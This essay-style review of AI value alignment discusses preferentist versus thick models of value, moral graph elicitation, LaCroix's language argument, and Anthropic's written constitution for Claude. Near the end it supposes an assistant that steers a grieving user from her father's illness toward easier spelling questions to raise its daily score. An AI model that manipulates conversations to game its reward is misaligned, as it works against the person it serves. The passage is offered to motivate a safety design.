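Knowing people's reasons doesn't settle what a system should do when their preferences change. Someone who has been poor for years may have learned to want very little, and her new preferences may be no better informed than her old ones. A system that serves whatever she currently wants might shift her preferences towards things that are easier to provide.

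Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore align AI systems with standards that fit their social roles. A general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, and everyone affected should have a say in those standards. Pharmacists already work somewhat like this. A good pharmacist doesn't need to know a customer's whole utility function to refuse to sell them a dangerous quantity of sleeping tablets. People with very different values can often agree on what a pharmacist should do, even if they could never agree on how to combine their preferences.

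But pharmacists have had centuries to work out their duties, while general-purpose AI assistants are new. Standards for these assistants would also need thick words such as "respect" and "care", and people can disagree about how to apply them, as the two nurses did about dignity.

### How alignment researchers treat values

The review *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which builds on this criticism, gives some idea of how common the preferentist approach is. The reviewers collected 576 papers that cite four influential papers on training AI systems with human feedback. They kept the 94 that treat values as a central concern, and at least two people annotated each one. Of these 94, 79% neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% use some form of utility maximisation. Only 3% describe values thickly, as part of the lives of the people who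 hold them, and 91% don't specify whose values a system should follow.

These percentages are rough. The annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but most papers didn't, so they would often have agreed by chance. They scored 0.22 on a measure that corrects for this, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed only 53% of the time on whether a description was thin or thick. The choice of starting papers also favours the result, because researchers who cite work on learning from preferences are likely to use preferences themselves.

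Mazeika and colleagues found that the choices of more capable language models fit a utility function better. The reviewers also ask whether this is surprising, since developers train these models with methods that assume utility maximisation. If training explains the fit, then the fit is poor evidence that the human values expressed in the models' training texts have the form of a utility function.

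*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviews 172 papers and defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. On this definition, alignment wouldn't be finished once a system had learned a set of preferences.

### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want AI systems, companies, markets and governments all to use a richer format for values. They describe how a social media company reduces a person's wish for meaningful connection to "daily active users", and its investors reduce that to quarterly revenue, so each number captures less of what the person wanted.

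They think preferences and plain text both fail to represent values. Preferences don't distinguish a value from an addiction, because both can lead to the same choices. Plain text can express anything, including slogans such as "Family Values", which may show only someone's political side.

A thick model of value also records why a person holds a value and how it connects to her other values and her community's practices. For example, it might record that a woman values honesty because it enables trust, and looks after her health to be there for her children. Edelman and colleagues compare such a model to a grammar, because it restricts what can count as a value without determining which values anyone should have.

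They suggest several tests for separating lasting values from passing preferences. A value should be part of living well and not merely a means to something else, which excludes acquiring wealth. It should come from dealing with real moral situations, or people should accept it as a justification for what they do. It should also remain useful to different people in different circumstances, as honesty does. A change in someone's values counts as an improvement if the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. When honesty conflicts with tact, for instance, a person might come to value respect for the people she talks to, which explains when each should come first.

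Suppose Nora scrolls through her phone until two in the morning. A system that learned from her behaviour would infer that she wants more of the same. If someone asks her what makes an evening online worthwhile, she may say hearing from old friends. A thick model would record the friendships as a value and leave out the scrolling.

These tests depend on judgments about what living well involves. Edelman and colleagues make a similar complaint about economists who exclude choices made under addiction or with too little information. They argue that nothing in a theory of preferences determines which choices to exclude. Their own approach also requires such judgments, although it makes them explicit. They acknowledge that most work on thick models is theoretical.

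Their main worked example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that Klingefjord and others developed. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would attend to when choosing an answer, because asking which answer they prefer would probably just divide them into two camps. Some people at first wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have an abortion, because of the Bible. On reflection, they decided that she should have a chance to talk to mentors she trusts and to connect the choice to her own faith and conscience.

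Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one of these values to another in that situation. Each judgment becomes an arrow between two values, and an algorithm uses the resulting graph to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value wasn't ranked wisest.

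This shows that people who disagree about abortion can accept a common procedure for deciding how a chatbot should talk about it, but not that the method found values they already had. Edelman and colleagues warn that in long conversations with an AI system, it becomes hard to tell what people think from suggestions they merely accept. An interview by a language model carries the same risk.

### Whether alignment requires language

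Millidge thinks values come largely from language. In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2024) argues that nobody can align complex values without language, which could be true even if Millidge is wrong. LaCroix's argument has three premises.

**Alignment is a principal–agent problem.** Economists use this term for the difficulties when one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act on its behalf, as when a homeowner hires a builder. In AI alignment, the principal is a person or a group and the agent is an AI system.

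**Principal–agent problems are fundamentally about information.** In a standard economic model, if the agent has no private information, the principal can write a contract that makes the agent do what the principal wants, even if their aims conflict. Conflicting aims alone therefore don't cause a problem, and a problem can arise without them. Suppose one player picks a number and another has to guess it, and both win a prize if the guess is right. They want the same thing, but will probably fail if they can't communicate.

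**Language is a uniquely flexible way to transfer information.** People can combine words into phrases, and phrases into longer phrases, to specify what they want as precisely as they like. A parent can ask for a shelf low enough for her daughter to reach but too high for the dog.

LaCroix concludes that a person and an AI system can't be aligned without language when one has enough complex information that the other lacks. His second argument starts from early AI programs, which followed explicit rules and broke down in situations the researchers who wrote them hadn't foreseen. Today's systems learn how to act, but their designers still fix the objectives in advance, so LaCroix expects the objectives to break down in a similar way. A system could try to learn objectives from people's behaviour, but any behaviour fits many objectives, and asking people is much quicker.

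The second premise is the easiest to dispute. The result about contracts assumes that the principal can enforce them, for example by withholding pay. People may not be able to enforce anything against a very capable AI system, even if they know exactly what its objective is. LaCroix concedes in a footnote that the economic model is an idealisation and might not apply to real interactions. He also defines the alignment problem so that it can arise from either a misaligned objective or unequal information, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only information matters.

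One can also accept all three premises and still doubt the conclusion, because even if language is the best way to transfer information, another way might be good enough. LaCroix thinks his arguments support at least the weaker claim that language is highly valuable for alignment. People also can't describe a value more precisely than they hold it. For example, Nora can't tell an assistant exactly when leaving a dog alone becomes cruel if she has no exact view.

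LaCroix doesn't claim that language is sufficient, since people who speak the same language often disagree on values. He also sees little reason for optimism in language models, which he thinks learn the form of language without its meaning. But he allows that a purely functional understanding might be enough, and says a future model that showed real understanding and was better aligned would support his claim. A well-aligned system that couldn't use language, but faced problems as complicated as those people face, would count against it.

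### A written constitution in training

Some developers already write values down in ordinary language. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its model Claude. They wrote it mainly for Claude to read. They use words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because they expect a model that learned from human text to reason with human concepts.

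Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of Claude's training, and Claude generates training data from it. These data include material that explains the constitution, conversations in which it might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude also uses the principles to criticise and revise its own responses during training. In related experiments, Anthropic researchers first train a model on artificial documents, such as stories and descriptions of who Claude is, and then on chat transcripts. A sentence about honesty thus becomes thousands of examples, and training on them changes the numbers inside the network.

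Written principles can conflict. Edelman and colleagues imagine a student who asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam. A principle of being helpful favours giving the answers, while a principle of supporting academic integrity favours refusing. The system could also explain the underlying ideas and leave the exam questions to the student. Edelman and colleagues argue that the wording of the principles alone doesn't determine which response is right, so a model relies on patterns in its training data and may decide differently next time.

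According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), earlier versions of Anthropic's constitution listed separate rules, while the new one emphasises the rationale for each principle. If a constitution explained that help should serve what people would want on reflection, a model could infer that it should teach a student instead of giving her the answers. The explanation would be less useful if she asked only whether her answer to question three was correct. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document describes, so publishing it isn't evidence that Claude follows it.

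### Whether a ranking comes back

A defender of utility functions can reply that a system guided by words must still choose one response over another, so its behaviour will reveal a ranking. All these proposals produce rankings at some point. Ruth weighs her evaluations to rank the jobs, the moral graph compares values in pairs, and Claude ranks possible responses when it generates training data. Words and numbers can therefore have different roles, with words giving the reasons for a ranking that a network then learns.

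However, having to choose doesn't by itself guarantee a single consistent ranking. A system's choices do fit one if it picks exactly one option from every finite menu and removing an option it didn't pick never changes its choice. Its choices between pairs then can't form a circle. Suppose it picked A over B, B over C and C over A. If it then picked A from a menu of all three, removing B should leave A as its choice, but it picks C over A. Picking B or C leads to the same contradiction. Whatever it picks from a longer menu must also be its choice when paired with any other option on that menu, so one complete and transitive ranking fits all its choices.

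A system that understands politeness may violate this condition on purpose. Suppose a polite guest takes the medium slice of cake only when there is a larger one. If his host removes the larger slice, he changes his choice, even though he wasn't going to take that slice. Describing his options in more detail can restore a ranking, but it risks making the ranking trivial.

Rankings that depend on context also cause a practical problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss an assistant that scores its responses differently depending on context, such as the request it has received. Suppose a good response gets 9 points when Ruth asks about spelling and 5 when she asks about her father's illness. Within each conversation, the assistant ranks its responses sensibly. But if it also maximises its total for the day, it has a reason to steer her from her father's illness to spelling, because each switch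 gains it 4 points.

They suggest that such an assistant should rank two possible days only if both contain the same contexts in the same order. It would then try to answer every question well but have no reason to prefer one question to another. No single utility function represents these preferences, because they leave many pairs of days unranked. Here the missing rankings are a safety feature, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how to build them into large systems.

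The reply is also weak when the person's own ranking is incomplete. Suppose an assistant has to act for Priya, who ranks neither a law job nor a design job above the other. The assistant could toss a coin to choose between them, and still toss a coin if the law job paid £500 a year more, but always choose the better-paid law job over the original one. By the small-improvement argument, the coin tosses can't mean that the options have equal utility, so the gap in Priya's ranking is visible in the assistant's behaviour.

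The assistant could instead ask Priya. We could then say that it ranks asking above deciding for her, but we still wouldn't know how law compares with design. If it has no time to ask and always picks law, its choices fit a complete ranking, but anyone who fitted a utility function to them would mistake the assistant's way of breaking ties for something Priya values.
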